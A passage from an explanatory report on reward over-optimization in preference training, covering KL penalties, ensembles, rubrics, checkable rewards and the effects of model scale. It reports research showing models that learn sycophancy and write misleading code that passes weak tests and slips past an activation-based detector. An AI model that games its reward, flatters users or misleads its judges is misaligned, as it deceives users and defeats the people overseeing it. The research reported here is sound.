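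The weighting may not account for most of the improvement. Ackermann and colleagues also measured the KL penalty from the latest policy instead of the original one. In a separate set of runs, that change alone raised the win rate from 59.6% to 67.5%, and the full method reached 71.7%. They also flattened the weights so much that a pair a million times more likely under the new policy counted less than 2% more.

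Another option is to train several reward models and combine their scores, so that an output must satisfy all or most of them. Lambert and Calandra cite one study in which these ensembles reduced over-optimization and another in which they did not eliminate it. Reward models fitted to the same labels may well share the same mistakes.

Rubrics make a judge's criteria explicit, but a badly chosen rubric can introduce a new bias. Bhattacharjee and colleagues deliberately picked values that were likely to favor agreement, such as supportiveness and social harmony. They trained a 3-billion-parameter model with rubrics that emphasized these values and with rubrics that played them down. After 1,000 steps, inappropriate agreement was only about 3 percentage points higher with the rubrics that emphasized them. Randomly chosen values raised it in some cases and lowered it in others.

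Rewards that a program can check avoid human misjudgment, and the experiment by Wen and colleagues supports using them for tasks that have a right answer. But the check has to be thorough. The misleading programs in that experiment also came from a checkable reward, which used only the two simplest tests from a full set that averaged 34 per problem. No such check exists for a summary or a piece of advice.

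Developers can also help people judge by having language models break a task into parts, write test cases, criticize an answer or debate each other in front of the judge. Wen and colleagues note that few studies have tested these methods on errors as subtle and misleading as the ones they found. They also tested a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had been nearly perfect at spotting bad code from a model deliberately trained to write it, but did little better than chance on their RLHF-trained model.

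Sharma and colleagues made a reward model less sycophantic simply by placing a user's request for truthful answers before each conversation it scored. After OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update, it added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to let concerns about a model's behavior block a release even when user ratings are good.

### Larger reward models and larger policies

With a larger reward model, preference training can go further before over-optimization sets in, and training with larger judge models generally produced better story-writing models. The small InstructGPT model had this advantage because its reward model was larger than it was.

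The evidence on larger policies is mixed. The OpenAI researchers compared policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters trained against the same reward model. The larger one started out better and gained less, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence, and the gap between predicted and gold scores was nearly the same. Among the story writers trained by a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, however, the largest policy, with 8 billion parameters, reached the highest peak but declined soonest. It peaked around step 130 and the 4-billion-parameter policy around step 320, while the two smaller ones were still near their best at the end. Larger policies may find a judge's weaknesses sooner, although Raychev and colleagues did not establish the cause. Larger policies showed no such disadvantage when trained by single-letter judges.

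*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* found a weakness in small models, which relied more than larger ones on simple features such as response length.

None of these experiments tested whether size helps when the human judges are wrong. A larger reward model predicts people's choices more accurately, including the mistaken ones. Larger policies can also take on harder tasks, and Sharma and colleagues found that people without reference material chose the truthful answer less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. Unless judges get better help, they will be unable to check a growing share of what large models write.
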